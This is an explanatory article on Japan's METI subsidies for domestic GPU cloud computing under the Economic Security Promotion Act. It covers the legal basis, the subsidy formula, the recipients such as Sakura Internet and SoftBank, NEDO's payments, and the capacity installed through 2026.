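# Japan's subsidies for domestic GPU clouds under the Economic Security Promotion Act

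## Why Japan treated cloud computing as a matter of economic security

In 2023 and 2024 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) agreed to pay part of the cost of AI computing centres that companies would build in Japan and rent out. The companies include the web and server host Sakura Internet, the telecommunications groups SoftBank and KDDI, and GMO Internet Group. *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について*, by the METI official 杉之尾 (2024), lists six plans that METI approved in 2024, with maximum subsidies totalling about 115 billion yen, and five earlier ones. Together with a larger state research computer, these centres were to give Japan 60 EFLOPS of AI computing by the end of fiscal 2027, in March 2028.

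The centres run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed them to draw images, but AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. A GPU cloud rents out these chips over a network. Much of the demand comes from developers of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then write, translate or answer questions. In training, a developer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, which can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Inference, the use of the finished model, takes little computing per answer, but the demand lasts as long as people use the model. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many purposes.

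One EFLOPS is 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. METI counts theoretical peak speed at half precision (16-bit numbers) and excludes the speed-ups that some chips achieve on data containing many zeros. On that measure, one Nvidia H100, the sample chip on METI's application form, delivers about 0.99 PFLOPS (thousandths of an EFLOPS). So 1 EFLOPS takes roughly 1,000 H100s, and the national goal would take roughly 60,000. Before the subsidies, the largest AI computer in Japan was ABCI, at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Some 3,000 users shared its 0.8 EFLOPS, and 杉之尾 put the computing power behind the world's most advanced models at more than ten times that amount.

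### How the Act works

The Government of Japan pays the subsidies under its *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security through Integrated Implementation* (2022), usually called the Economic Security Promotion Act. Under Article 7, the cabinet can designate a "specified critical product" by order. The Cabinet Secretariat's *第２回サプライチェーン強靱化に関する検討会合（2023年10月16日）資料* (2023) sets out four tests for designation. People's survival, or daily life and the economy at large, must depend on the product. Japan must rely too heavily on outside suppliers for it, or be likely to. There must be a real likelihood that outside action would interrupt supply. Finally, this law in particular must be needed because other programmes do not already cover the case.

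Once the cabinet has designated a product, the responsible minister publishes a policy for it (Article 8). A company can then submit a plan for ensuring supply, which the minister approves if it fits the policy and the company has the staff and finance to carry it out (Article 9). According to METI's *重要物資安定供給業務について* (2022), financial support comes separately, after approval, from a fund. For cloud programs, this fund is held by the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency. The company must report on its plan every year, and the minister can withdraw approval if the company does not follow it.

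The cabinet approved the first eleven designations on 20 December 2022, and they took effect three days later. Ten are physical goods, including fertiliser, batteries, semiconductors and ship parts. The other, item eight in the Government of Japan's *経済施策を一体的に講ずることによる安全保障の確保の推進に関する法律施行令* (2022), is software for systems that let other people use computers for information processing over the internet or a similar network. METI calls this software "cloud programs". It published its policy for them on 19 January 2023 and revised it on 5 February 2024. In April 2023, a University of Tokyo plan for cloud programs became the first plan that any ministry approved under the scheme.

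### METI's argument

METI was worried about cloud computing before the designation. Its July 2022 slides, *次世代の情報処理基盤の構築に向けて*, compared Japan's 38.6% share of world mainframe shipments in 2001 with its 2.6% share of the world cloud market in 2020, and warned that the country could lose its technical knowledge of information processing. The comparison is rough because both charts divide the market by region and leave unclear whether they count sellers or buyers.

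METI sets out the full argument in *インターネットその他の高度情報通信ネットワークを通じて電子計算機（入出力装置を含む。）を他人の情報処理の用に供するシステムに用いるプログラムに係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針* (2023), the policy that Article 8 requires. The policy covers the "basic cloud", meaning services that supply the servers, networks and development environments on which customers build their own systems, not finished applications such as e-mail. METI expected the basic cloud to spread from office systems to companies' core systems, government services and the control of infrastructure such as electricity and gas. Customers cannot easily switch, because the underlying programs depend on one another, testing a replacement is very expensive, and some of the programs are not on the market.

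Companies with their main business base in Japan held about 30% of the domestic market for these services, and their share was falling. They sold almost nothing abroad. Three American companies and one Chinese company together held about 70% of the global market.

METI attributed the decline mainly to scale. A cloud provider sells one standard service from very large facilities, so its cost per customer falls as it grows. The leaders can then invest more than their rivals, which widens the gap. Japanese suppliers also earned too little to fund a standard product. Their customers had treated IT as a cost and bought custom systems from competing bidders, while the suppliers charged for labour at thin margins. METI conceded that domestic companies did not fully have some of the technology that the leaders already used, such as software that automatically adjusts computing capacity to demand.

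METI projected that if this trend continued, domestic companies would give up the business and Japan would lose the people who can develop cloud programs, some of whom had already left for leading foreign companies. The data of government and critical industries would depend on foreign services. A foreign service might stop, halting its users' operations, or someone might gain improper access to data in circumstances outside Japan's direct control.

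The market figures are good evidence of dependence. They are weaker evidence that Japanese providers would withdraw, because METI also expected the domestic market to grow from 778 billion yen in fiscal 2020 to about 1.3 trillion yen in fiscal 2024. Companies whose combined share fell from 30% to 20% over those years would still have increased their sales, though they would have fallen further behind on cost. The evidence is weakest on the third of the four tests, interruption from outside. METI gave it two short paragraphs and cited no case of a foreign provider cutting off Japanese customers.

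METI's stated goal was for companies based in Japan to be able to supply basic cloud services on a sustainable basis by fiscal 2027. It set no market share target. It cited other governments with similar aims, including France, which had set aside 1.8 billion euros for a national cloud strategy, and Germany, with about 750 million euros.

### From software to hardware

That argument does not itself call for GPUs, but Article 7 of the Act covers the equipment and devices needed to produce critical products as well as the products themselves. METI accordingly offered two kinds of subsidy. One pays for the development of basic cloud programs, such as the automatic scaling that domestic companies lacked. The other pays for "advanced computers", which METI classed as the production base for those programs. METI reasoned that software for managing supercomputers, AI computers and quantum computers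 was still immature and that nobody yet knew the right method, so developers would have to find it by trial and error on the machines themselves, which few companies had access to. METI's *Q&A（クラウドプログラム）* (2024) follows this classification, telling applicants who want to install machines to write "computer" in the box for the critical product or the materials needed to produce it.

The government then extended this reasoning to AI models. In a slide circulating by November 2023, the Cabinet Secretariat named foundation models among the next generation of basic cloud programs and warned that Japanese companies would lose more of the cloud market if they could not develop them. In December METI surveyed possible applicants, and its *AI基盤モデルの開発環境整備に係る事前調査について* uses the phrase "AI foundation models (basic cloud programs)". The 2024 application rules, METI's *クラウドプログラムの安定供給確保に係る供給確保計画の事前申請における留意事項について*,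 repeat the phrase and limit that round to computers for AI.

Foundation models fit METI's definition of a basic cloud program only loosely. A basic cloud program controls servers and data centres, and a language model does not. The two are similar in that developers can build many applications on either one. The revised policy of February 2024 does not equate them. In practice, though, the cloud label allowed a fund for cloud software to pay for machines that companies would use largely to train AI models. It also weakened the fund's connection to the 30% figure, which describes the general market for rented servers and platforms. A cluster of GPUs does little to help a ministry or a bank move its records off an American cloud.

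### Generative AI and the digital deficit

By this time generative AI had given METI a more direct reason to want GPUs. In May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council called for Japan to build its own generative AI research and development capacity as fast as possible, and METI took up that call in *競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発に係る事前調査について*. In a budget request for fiscal 2024, *生成AIに係る情報処理基盤産業振興事業*, the ministry added that a country has to understand how foundation models are built in order to judge their risks, and that this means developing some at home. When it announced five of the awards in *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024), it argued that any constraint on the supply of generative AI services could have an enormous impact on Japan, and that the country should therefore secure its own computing.

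Japanese-language models are part of this case. METI and NEDO help developers pay for computing through a programme called GENIAC. *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (秋元, 2025), a set of slides by another METI official, reported that one of the programme's models, with 100 billion parameters, had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. But 杉之尾 recorded that the developers in the programme's first round, in 2024, worked on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, so developers can evidently train Japanese models on American clouds. They needed enough computing at a price they could pay, and the best argument for the subsidies on this point is that Japan had so little affordable computing.

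METI officials also began citing the "digital deficit", the amount by which Japan's payments abroad for digital services exceed its receipts. The deficit was 5.4 trillion yen in 2023 and 6.7 trillion in 2024. METI projected that it would reach about 10 trillion by 2030, more than Japan spent on crude oil imports in 2021. In a February 2025 talk published in JIPDEC's *令和7年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2025), a METI official warned that greater use of foreign cloud and AI services would widen the deficit. 秋元 suggested that Japanese companies could narrow it by supplying computing themselves.

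Domestic GPU clouds could only partly narrow Japan's digital deficit. The deficit includes royalties for films and music and payments for online advertising, which GPU clouds do not affect. It also excludes goods, so when a Japanese company buys American GPUs and rents them to Japanese customers, the rental fees stay in Japan, but the deficit does not count the money sent abroad for the chips.

### The chips are American

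The same purchase raises a harder problem for the security argument, because it leaves a Japanese GPU cloud indirectly dependent on a foreign government. The examples of new chips in METI's application rules are launches by AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies. US export law still applies to American chips after they leave the country, and Washington could restrict further sales to Japan or attach conditions to them.

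METI presented the scheme as compatible with American technology. Its 2022 roadmap was to buy computers on the market in the short term and develop future ones jointly with the United States and other partners. In its policy for cloud programs, METI foresees cooperation with leading foreign companies, and its guidance allows a company based in Japan to apply even if it has foreign backing or a foreign partner. One item in the guidance covers foreign law by requiring applicants to confirm that the legal environment where they and their suppliers are headquartered does not affect stable supply, for example that no current foreign law would do so. A buyer of Nvidia chips can confirm this as long as the United States does not restrict sales to Japan, but the confirmation offers no protection if American policy changes.

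A "domestic" provider under this scheme also does not have to be Japanese-owned. METI looks at where a company has its main base for developing or operating the service, not at the nationality of its shareholders. The subsidies pay for machines in Japan, run by managers in Japan who report to METI each year, and the company has to offer capacity to outside developers at less than the usual market price. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run data centres in Japan, so the scheme was not needed just to have computing located there. The subsidised services differ in who decides what happens to them in a dispute and who gets capacity when it is scarce.

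The kind of dependence also changes. A foreign provider can suspend a cloud service overnight, whereas GPUs already installed in a Japanese data centre keep working if exports stop. This improves security, but only until the GPUs need replacing. METI asked companies to keep the machines in service for at least three years, a period that took into account how quickly computing changes. Operators rely on the American chipmakers for spare parts and software updates during that time, and for new GPUs when they replace the machines. METI warned in its 2022 slides that money may not be enough to obtain resources when they run short, a warning that applies to GPUs at least as much as to cloud services.

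Semiconductors are a separate designated product with their own policy. METI also supports work on a Japanese alternative to the American processors. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company that designs its own chips, is developing an AI accelerator with the internet provider IIJ and others, and as of 2024 planned it for 2026. 杉之尾 justified that support by the need to cut AI's electricity use and did not mention security of supply.

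## How the subsidies were set and who received them

Before the 2024 round, METI used its December survey to collect draft applications and cost estimates from possible applicants until 17 January. It had already proposed the share of costs it would pay, but planned to set an upper limit based on the replies. When it opened the round on 5 February, it capped eligible costs at 7.7 billion yen per EFLOPS. Companies therefore supplied some of the evidence used to limit their own subsidies, and they had reason not to understate their costs.

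Applicants had three weeks, until 26 February, to submit a supply plan. They had to consult METI beforehand and finish any corrections by that date. METI then reviewed the plans, with advice from outside experts, and told each company the result in writing. NEDO reviewed each approved company's grant application before deciding on it.

Machines that a company ordered before METI's approval did not qualify for the subsidy, which mattered because chips were scarce. After approval, the company could order machines without waiting for NEDO if it had asked to do so in its plan.

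NEDO normally pays after the company has spent the money, but it can pay in advance where it sees a need. The company reports its spending when the project ends, or at the end of each fiscal year if the project is still running. NEDO checks the report, visits the site if necessary, fixes the amount and pays. Under NEDO's grant rules, METI decides what share of the cost the grant covers. NEDO applies that share to the company's actual eligible spending and sets a yearly limit for multi-year projects. A company whose machines cost less than planned therefore receives less than the maximum subsidy.

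For a period that NEDO sets, a company that receives a grant needs NEDO's permission to sell, scrap or repurpose equipment worth 500,000 yen or more, or to pledge it as collateral. If the company misuses the money or breaks the conditions, NEDO can cancel the grant and reclaim what it has paid, with a surcharge of 10.95% a year. The company also needs METI's approval to delay the start of the service, reduce its capacity or switch to a slower machine.

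### Conditions and preferences

To get METI's approval for AI computers, a company had to have at least 0.75 EFLOPS in service by the end of September 2025, halfway through fiscal 2025, or at least 7.5 EFLOPS by the end of fiscal 2027. It then had to maintain that capacity throughout its plan, which had to last at least three years after installation. The two thresholds equal about 760 and 7,600 Nvidia H100 chips, so a small company could qualify if it built quickly.

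The company also had to manage the service mainly from Japan, plan for at least 100 users and charge less than the market price. METI set no minimum discount. Applicants submitted their own prices with a reference price for similar computers, and METI judged whether the comparison was fair. The user test was also loose because it counted users rather than hours of use, so a customer who rented a few chips for a day could count as much as one who trained a large model for months.

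Among the plans that met these conditions, METI favoured those that would start early and on a large scale, with definite arrangements for data centres and servers. Its criteria also covered memory, storage and networking, which the EFLOPS figure does not include but which can limit training across many chips. Reviewers considered the applicant's finances and experience, whether start-ups could afford the service, and whether the company would keep investing after the plan ended.

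METI measured supply to outside developers more precisely than its other criteria. Each applicant stated on its form how much capacity it would offer outside its own group and for how long. METI multiplied the two figures and rated plans with a larger result more highly. A company with 1 EFLOPS that rented out half of it for two years and kept the rest for its own language model would score 1 EFLOPS-year. A company could use some of the capacity itself, but this did not raise its score under this criterion. METI defined the applicant's group as companies linked by 100% ownership, so a subsidiary with even a small outside shareholder could count as an outside developer.

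### The subsidy formula

The maximum grant depended on three quantities: the eligible cost C, the capacity E in EFLOPS and the grant rate r.

Grant ≤ r × min(C, 7.7 billion yen × E)

The subsidy covered half of eligible costs for universities, public research institutes and companies with up to 2,000 employees, and one third for larger companies. METI counted only the applicant's own employees, not its whole group's, but it excluded smaller companies that it treated as part of a large one. Eligible costs included buildings, servers, maintenance, staff and electricity if the project directly needed them.

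The cap works out at about 7.6 million yen of eligible cost per H100, which allows a grant of up to 3.8 million yen at the higher rate or 2.5 million at the lower one. The state shared the cost of each additional yen spent up to the cap, but the company paid everything above it, which gave it a stronger reason to economise.

A plan needed at least 0.75 EFLOPS to qualify. At 7.7 billion yen per EFLOPS, the cap on eligible cost for a plan of that size was 5.775 billion yen, so the maximum grant was 2.89 billion yen at the one-half rate or 1.925 billion at the one-third rate. GMO Internet Group's maximum subsidy was about 1.93 billion yen, so it probably proposed the minimum capacity and qualified for the one-third rate, although a one-half grant on 3.86 billion yen of cost would give the same figure.

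The formula set only the maximum grant. Because its budget was limited, METI reserved the right to lower the cap on eligible cost, depending on the number of applications and how well each plan matched its preferences. The review could affect the size of a grant as well as whether it was approved.

### Counting chips that nobody had announced

Companies could schedule purchases as late as March 2028, when they would be buying chips whose speeds manufacturers had not yet published at the time of application. METI needed an estimate of those speeds to check whether a plan reached 7.5 EFLOPS and to calculate the cap. It told applicants to take the speed of a comparable current chip and multiply it by a factor that depended on when they expected the manufacturer to announce the new chip.

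| Expected announcement | Speed counted, relative to the current chip |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 150% |
| 2025 | 200% |
| 2026 | 250% |
| 2027 | 300% |

The cap on eligible costs was about 7.6 billion yen for a thousand H100s and about 22.9 billion yen for a thousand successor GPUs due to be announced in 2027. A thousand of the successors also counted as nearly 3 EFLOPS, so a company could reach the 7.5 EFLOPS threshold with about 2,500 of them instead of 7,600 H100s.

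Some allowance of this kind was reasonable, since newer chips are usually faster and more expensive. But it rewarded companies for delaying some purchases, while METI's reviewers favoured an early start. Companies whose machines cost more than the cap allowed had the most to gain, because each unannounced chip raised the spending that the state would share.

To prevent the more obvious abuses, METI did not count a manufacturer's roadmap as an announcement; the manufacturer had to publish the product formally, with its specifications. Applicants planning to buy low-end chips also could not use a high-end chip as the basis for comparison. The estimates could still be wrong. If a new chip proved slower than METI had assumed, the state would have based its cap on capacity that did not exist, and if it proved faster, Japan would get more computing for the same money. Neither the application rules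 nor METI's Q&A provides for recalculating the cap once the real speed is known, so any total for planned capacity from 2024 may include some assumed speeds.

### The eleven approvals

Of the eleven approved plans, METI described the last six, from April and May 2024, as GPU clouds or AI computing. METI's register of approved plans lists the five earlier ones only under the general label "cloud program", which can also cover cloud software and quantum computers.

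| Approved | Recipient | Purpose | Supplementary budget | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2023 | University of Tokyo | Cloud program, type not specified | Fiscal 2022 | about 4.2 (estimate) |
| 16 June 2023 | Sakura Internet | Cloud program, type not specified | Fiscal 2022 | 6.8 |
| 7 July 2023 | SoftBank | Cloud program, type not specified | Fiscal 2022 | 5.3 |
| 2 November 2023 | Xeureka | Cloud program, type not specified | Fiscal 2022 | about 1.1 (estimate) |
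| 20 February 2024 | Sakura Internet | Cloud program, type not specified | Fiscal 2022 | about 0.6 (estimate) |
| 15 April 2024 | GMO Internet Group | GPU cloud | Fiscal 2023 | 1.93 |
| 15 April 2024 | Sakura Internet | GPU cloud | Fiscal 2023 | 50.1 |
| 19 April 2024 | RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | GPU cloud | Fiscal 2023 | 2.56 |
| 19 April 2024 | KDDI | GPU cloud | Fiscal 2023 | 10.24 |
| 19 April 2024 | Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | GPU cloud | Fiscal 2023 | 7.70 |
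| 10 May 2024 | SoftBank | GPU cloud | Fiscal 2023 | 42.1 |

The five awards that METI announced together in April 2024 totaled 72.5 billion yen. The minister gave the figure for SoftBank's second award in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024). For the 2023 awards, Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists up to 6.8 billion yen for Sakura in *Japan* (2023) and up to 5.3 billion yen for SoftBank in a separate entry.

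Sakura and SoftBank won 92.2 billion yen of the 114.6 billion that METI awarded in April and May 2024, or about 80%. SoftBank also had a large use of its own for the machines. Its subsidiary SB Intuitions said in *Further Capital Spending and Expansion of AI Computing Platforms by SoftBank Corp* (2024), published on the day of the second approval, that it was using the group's AI computing platform to develop a language model with 390 billion parameters.

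The maximum subsidies also imply a minimum for the capacity that companies promised. At the one-third rate, the cap allows at most 2.57 billion yen per EFLOPS, so SoftBank's award implies a plan for at least 16.4 EFLOPS and KDDI's for about 4. If Sakura and Highreso qualified for the one-half rate, their awards imply at least 13 and 2 EFLOPS. Adding the minimum of 0.75 EFLOPS each for GMO and RUTILEA brings the six plans to at least 37 EFLOPS. When METI approved SoftBank's plan, the minister said he expected Japan to reach its goal of 60 EFLOPS. The rest would have to come from capacity above these minimums, from earlier projects and from the state's own ABCI computer.

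### Where the money came from

The government paid for the awards from two supplementary budgets, which add to the regular budget during the year. METI attributed the five earlier awards to the supplementary budget for fiscal 2022 and the six GPU clouds to the one for fiscal 2023, which provided 116.6 billion yen. The fiscal 2023 budget also set aside 40 billion yen for ABCI. According to NEDO's overview of the fund that METI finances, the cloud budget totalled 136.6 billion yen at the end of March 2026. Subtracting the 116.6 billion leaves 20 billion yen for the first round.

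The six GPU clouds took up 98% of the money for their round, so any sizeable new round would have needed a new budget. METI had warned applicants that once the money ran out, it could not approve plans that depended on the fund. In March 2026, NEDO still counted eleven approved cloud plans.

NEDO probably granted all six GPU clouds their maximum subsidy, based on the accounts METI publishes for the fund every quarter. These are titled *新経済・財政再生計画改革工程表 2022・2023・2024 に基づく四半期ごとの支出状況と基金残高の公表* (2026 for the October to December 2025 issue). For July to September 2024, METI recorded new cloud grants of 54.289 billion yen, which matches the combined maximum for SoftBank, Highreso, RUTILEA and GMO. For April to June of that year, it recorded 60.942 billion, about 0.6 billion more than the combined maximum for Sakura and KDDI.

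The three estimates in the table of approvals are based on the same accounts. The additional 0.6 billion yen probably went to Sakura's plan of February 2024. Xeureka's plan probably accounts for the 1.083 billion yen that METI recorded as newly granted in January to March 2024. By September 2024, NEDO had granted about 132.6 billion yen in all. Subtracting the other ten awards leaves about 4.2 billion yen for the University of Tokyo.

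### What NEDO has paid

Payments have lagged far behind the grants. All figures in this table are in billions of yen.

| Quarter | Newly granted | Paid | Balance at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 1.083 | 7.581 | 129.017 |
| April–June 2024 | 60.942 | 0 | 129.017 |
| July–September 2024 | 54.289 | 3.851 | 125.166 |
| October–December 2024 | – | about 15.6 (from the balances) | about 109.6 |
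| January–March 2025 | 0 | 24.191 | 85.425 |
| April–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 85.425 |
| July–September 2025 | 0 | 2.146 | 83.280 |
| October–December 2025 | 0 | 0.549 | 82.731 |

By the end of 2025, NEDO had paid out about 53.9 billion yen, or 41% of what it had granted. It paid almost three quarters of that in the six months to March 2025, and only 2.7 billion yen in the next nine months.

Construction may have continued during the pause, because NEDO makes most of its payments in the last quarter of the fiscal year. In fiscal 2025 it paid 146.9 billion yen across all the products it handles under the Act, including batteries and semiconductors, but it had paid only about 4 billion of that by December. Cloud companies may therefore have received a large payment between January and March 2026, which would raise the 41%.

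The accounts show no sign that NEDO cancelled or reclaimed a cloud grant. METI enters a negative figure when a grant shrinks, as it did in July to September 2025 for a reduction of about 1.1 billion yen for machine tools and industrial robots. It entered none for cloud programs from January to September 2024 or during 2025. But these figures are net totals for all the cloud plans, so an increase for one company could hide a cut for another. A company could also have changed its machines or delayed its service, with METI's approval, without any change in its grant.

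METI reported that the money NEDO had not yet committed to any cloud project rose from about 4.0 billion yen in September 2024 to 12.9 billion in March 2025. It gave no reason for the increase. By June, the reported figure was back to 3.9 billion, although NEDO had made no new grants. A temporary cut in one company's grant or an accounting error could have caused these changes. The March 2024 figure was also inconsistent with the next quarter's, by almost exactly the amount that NEDO had just paid, as if METI had subtracted the payment twice.

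At the end of 2025, the fund still held about 78.9 billion yen that NEDO had promised to cloud projects but not yet paid. The share of this money that companies eventually receive depends on how much they spend on eligible costs.

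## What the recipients built

METI reported in November 2025 that companies had installed about 9.8 EFLOPS of AI computing under the approved plans by the end of that March. The ministry still expected about 60 EFLOPS by March 2028. It gave no breakdown by company and did not mention the state's ABCI computer, which is part of the 60 EFLOPS goal, so the 9.8 EFLOPS may include machines outside the subsidy scheme.

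Two companies have since added a lot of capacity. SoftBank completed a system with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in July 2025. Sakura Internet put about 1,500 B200s, a Blackwell model, into service between August 2025 and February 2026. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 PFLOPS on METI's measure. If SoftBank's chips are equally fast, the two companies added about 12 EFLOPS and brought the national total to at least 22 EFLOPS by February 2026. Reaching 60 EFLOPS by March 2028 would then require adding about 18 EFLOPS a year, roughly 1.5 times what these two companies added in the eleven months after March 2025.

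The B200 also turned out to be faster than METI had assumed. Nvidia announced it in March 2024, a few weeks after the application deadline, so applicants had to count it at 1.5 times the speed of a current chip. It is actually nearly 2.3 times as fast as an H100. A company that promised 10 EFLOPS would have planned for about 6,700 of these chips but can now reach that capacity with about 4,400.

### Sakura Internet

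Sakura's subsidised machines are at Ishikari in Hokkaido, where the company already ran a large data centre. In its *2026年3月期期末 決算説明資料* (2026), SAKURA internet put its planned investment at about 113 billion yen and the maximum subsidy at 57.5 billion, and confirmed that the state would pay half of the cost. The 57.5 billion matches the sum of Sakura's three awards, one of which, 0.6 billion for the February 2024 plan, is estimated from the fund's accounts. The company expected to receive 56.5 billion yen from METI, exactly half of 113 billion, and gave fiscal 2030 as the end of the plan (SAKURA internet, 2026).

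By March 2026, Sakura had invested 52.1 billion yen, or 46% of the total.

| In service | Equipment | Chips | Cost (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | H100 servers | 2,000 | 11.5 |
| December 2024 | H100 servers | 800 | 5.0 |
| April 2025 | H100 servers | 40 | 0.2 |
| June 2025 | H200 servers | 1,072 | 7.9 |
| June 2025 | First container data centre | – | 3.0 |
| August 2025 | B200 servers | about 400 | 5.3 |
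| February 2026 | B200 servers | about 1,100 | 13.5 |
| February 2026 | Second container data centre | – | 4.8 |
| Year to March 2026 | Other, including extra cooling for the H100s | – | 0.7 |

The rows add up to slightly less than 52.1 billion because Sakura rounds each amount down. The roughly 5,400 chips provide about 7.2 EFLOPS at Nvidia's ratings. The first 2,000 H100s were part of the plan METI approved in June 2023, and Sakura finished installing them a year later. The rest belong to the much larger plan of April 2024.

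Sakura started on the second plan early. In September 2024 it ordered 800 more H100s because customer orders were strong, according to its notice *GPU クラウドサービスへの追加投資に関するお知らせ* (2024). It expected to pay 6.8 billion yen for the servers and network equipment, but later recorded a cost of 5.0 billion yen for that batch.

Sakura announced the purchase of B200s in April 2024, but by October it expected them to arrive late. It kept the order and bought 1,072 H200s to fill the gap, according to *GPU クラウドサービスへの追加投資に関するお知らせ* (さくらインターネット, 2024), its second notice with that title. An H200 is no faster than an H100 on METI's measure, but it has more memory. Sakura planned to offer the H200s from February 2025 and warned that winter weather could delay construction.

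The H200 service began in June 2025, the same month the first container data centre opened. The servers had probably arrived well before that. The other purchases in the table account for all of the 19.7 billion yen Sakura spent on generative AI servers in the year to March 2026, so the company seems to have booked the H200s before April 2025. If METI counted machines on delivery, its figure of 9.8 EFLOPS included about 1 EFLOPS of chips that customers could not yet use.

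Sakura chose containers because they need less construction on site than a conventional building. Liquid carries heat directly away from the servers and cools them more efficiently than air. Sakura budgeted 6.0 billion yen for the two container centres in the year to March 2026 and spent 7.7 billion. It spent 3.1 billion yen less than budgeted on servers for generative AI.

The B200s cost about 12.5 million yen each, including the servers and networks around them, compared with about 5.8 million for the first H100s and 7.4 million for the H200s. Per EFLOPS of computing power, they cost about 5.6 billion yen, slightly less than the 5.8 billion for the first H100s. With data centres included, Sakura has spent about 7.7 billion yen per EFLOPS on its second plan. That already equals METI's cap on eligible costs, and Sakura still has to pay for staff, maintenance and electricity, which the subsidy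 can also cover. Unless later chips cost less per EFLOPS, Sakura will probably have to bear part of the second plan's cost without state support.

TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, provides an outside check on one of the batches. In June 2026 it placed a B200 cluster at Sakura 63rd, with a measured speed of 37.79 PFLOPS. The ranking measures speed on 64-bit calculations, which these chips perform far more slowly, so the result is not comparable with METI's totals. The cluster's listed core count fits 140 servers with eight B200s each, or 1,120 chips in total, so the cluster is probably the batch of February 2026. Its theoretical peak would be about 2.5 EFLOPS on METI's measure.

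### The Rubin purchase

In April 2026 Sakura was still considering whether to buy a newer generation of chips. On 28 July its board decided to spend 26 billion yen on servers with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the successors to Blackwell, and on related equipment. This is Sakura's largest GPU purchase so far, equal to about 60% of its spending on all earlier batches combined. SAKURA internet's *Notice Regarding Investment in Infrastructure for Generative AI Services* (2026) schedules delivery for January 2027 but does not set a date for the start of service or disclose the number of chips.

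The purchase probably falls under the subsidised plan, but Sakura did not confirm this in the notice. In April, it had listed next-generation GPUs among the remaining items of the 113 billion yen plan. Its *1st Quarter of Fiscal Year Ending March 2027 Financial Results* (2026), published on the day of the decision, includes Rubin in the same investment schedule as the two plans METI had approved.

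The purchase could still receive a subsidy, even though Sakura expects to finance it mainly with bank loans and does not mention METI in the notice. Sakura also planned to borrow for the 800 H100s of September 2024, which it bought under the second plan, and NEDO normally pays after the recipient has spent the money. Sakura did not mention METI when it announced the H200s either, but it now counts them towards the plan.

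If the plan includes Rubin, Sakura's investment will reach about 78 billion yen. The company intends to spend another 4.4 billion on a generator building by March 2027 and is considering a third container data centre for 6.5 billion. Together, these would leave about 24 billion of the 113 billion.

Sakura's second award implies a plan for at least 13 EFLOPS, of which it had installed about 5.3 by February 2026. At the B200's cost per EFLOPS, 26 billion yen would buy another 4.7 and bring the second plan to about 10. To reach 13, Sakura would need either a lower cost per EFLOPS from the Rubin generation or another large order before March 2028. It reported in July that its existing data centres still had enough spare capacity for new GPUs.

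### SoftBank

SoftBank's second award implies a plan for at least 16.4 EFLOPS. The Blackwell system it completed in July 2025 would supply about 9 EFLOPS of that. METI listed the system as an example of recent progress under the approved plans, so the subsidy probably covers at least part of it.

SoftBank (2025) described the system as the largest AI computing platform in operation that used Blackwell GPUs in a DGX SuperPOD, Nvidia's standard design for linking many GPU servers into one machine. This comparison leaves out companies that connect the same chips in their own way.

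SoftBank also had older machines. Sakura's H100s account for about 2.8 of the 9.8 EFLOPS that METI reported for March 2025, which leaves about 7 for all the other recipients and possibly ABCI. SoftBank's total after July 2025 was therefore probably between 9 and 16 EFLOPS, more than Sakura's at either end of that range.

SoftBank first gave the Blackwell system to its subsidiary SB Intuitions. In May 2026, SoftBank announced a service called AI Data Center GPU Cloud and opened a trial version the same day (SoftBank, 2026). The service was due to launch in October, fifteen months after SoftBank had finished the Blackwell system. Sakura, by contrast, began renting out its first H100s while it was still installing the rest of the batch.

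### The smaller recipients

GMO Internet, the group company that runs GMO's GPU cloud, launched the service with H200s in November 2024, seven months after METI approved the plan. In May 2025 it decided to spend about 1.5 billion yen on more H200s. It added the B300, a later Blackwell chip, in December 2025, according to GMO インターネット (2026).

GMO then planned a larger purchase of up to 42 B300 servers for 6.9 billion yen, arriving from August 2026, according to japanir.jp's *Notice Regarding Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2026), a summary of a company filing. With the usual eight chips per server, that would add about 0.75 EFLOPS, as much as METI required in total from a small plan. In October 2026 GMO announced a second site for its GPU cloud in Ishikari, where Sakura also has a site. GMO, the property company Tokyu Land and the data centre operator Broadband Tower aim to open it by the end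 of the year, according to クラウド Watch's *GMOインターネット、北海道・石狩の再エネ100％データセンターに「GMO GPUクラウド」の新拠点を開設* (2026).

GMO probably bought the newer chips at its own expense. At the one-third subsidy rate, its award corresponds to eligible costs of about 5.8 billion yen. Enough H200s for the minimum capacity would cost 5.6 billion yen at the price Sakura paid, so the first service would have used up nearly all of the eligible costs. It is less clear whether GMO also paid the full cost of the H200s it added in 2025, because METI listed that expansion as an example of progress under the approved plans.

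Highreso, a GPU cloud company, has opened three data centres since METI approved its plan: Takamatsu in December 2024, Genkai in August 2025 and Ayagawa in March 2026 (ハイレゾ, 2026). The Takamatsu centre offered H200 GPUs from the start. Takamatsu and Ayagawa are in Kagawa Prefecture, and Genkai is in Saga Prefecture. The subsidy probably pays for the two Kagawa sites, because Highreso Kagawa shares the award.

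Highreso had to have 0.75 EFLOPS in service by the end of September 2025, unless its plan reached 7.5 EFLOPS. Its Ayagawa data center opened after that deadline, so if the plan covers only Kagawa, the Takamatsu data center had to meet the requirement alone.

KDDI's award implies at least 4 EFLOPS and eligible costs of about 31 billion yen. Its AI computing site is a data centre in Sakai, near Osaka. RUTILEA, which applied with AI Fukushima, had a much smaller plan, probably close to the minimum of 0.75 EFLOPS. METI named neither KDDI nor RUTILEA in its November 2025 examples of recent progress. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the examples covered only four companies, with one announcement each.

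Both companies faced a deadline of September 2025. KDDI could have avoided it by planning for 7.5 EFLOPS, nearly twice the minimum that its award implies. A company that missed the deadline would not necessarily have lost its subsidy, since METI can approve a later start.

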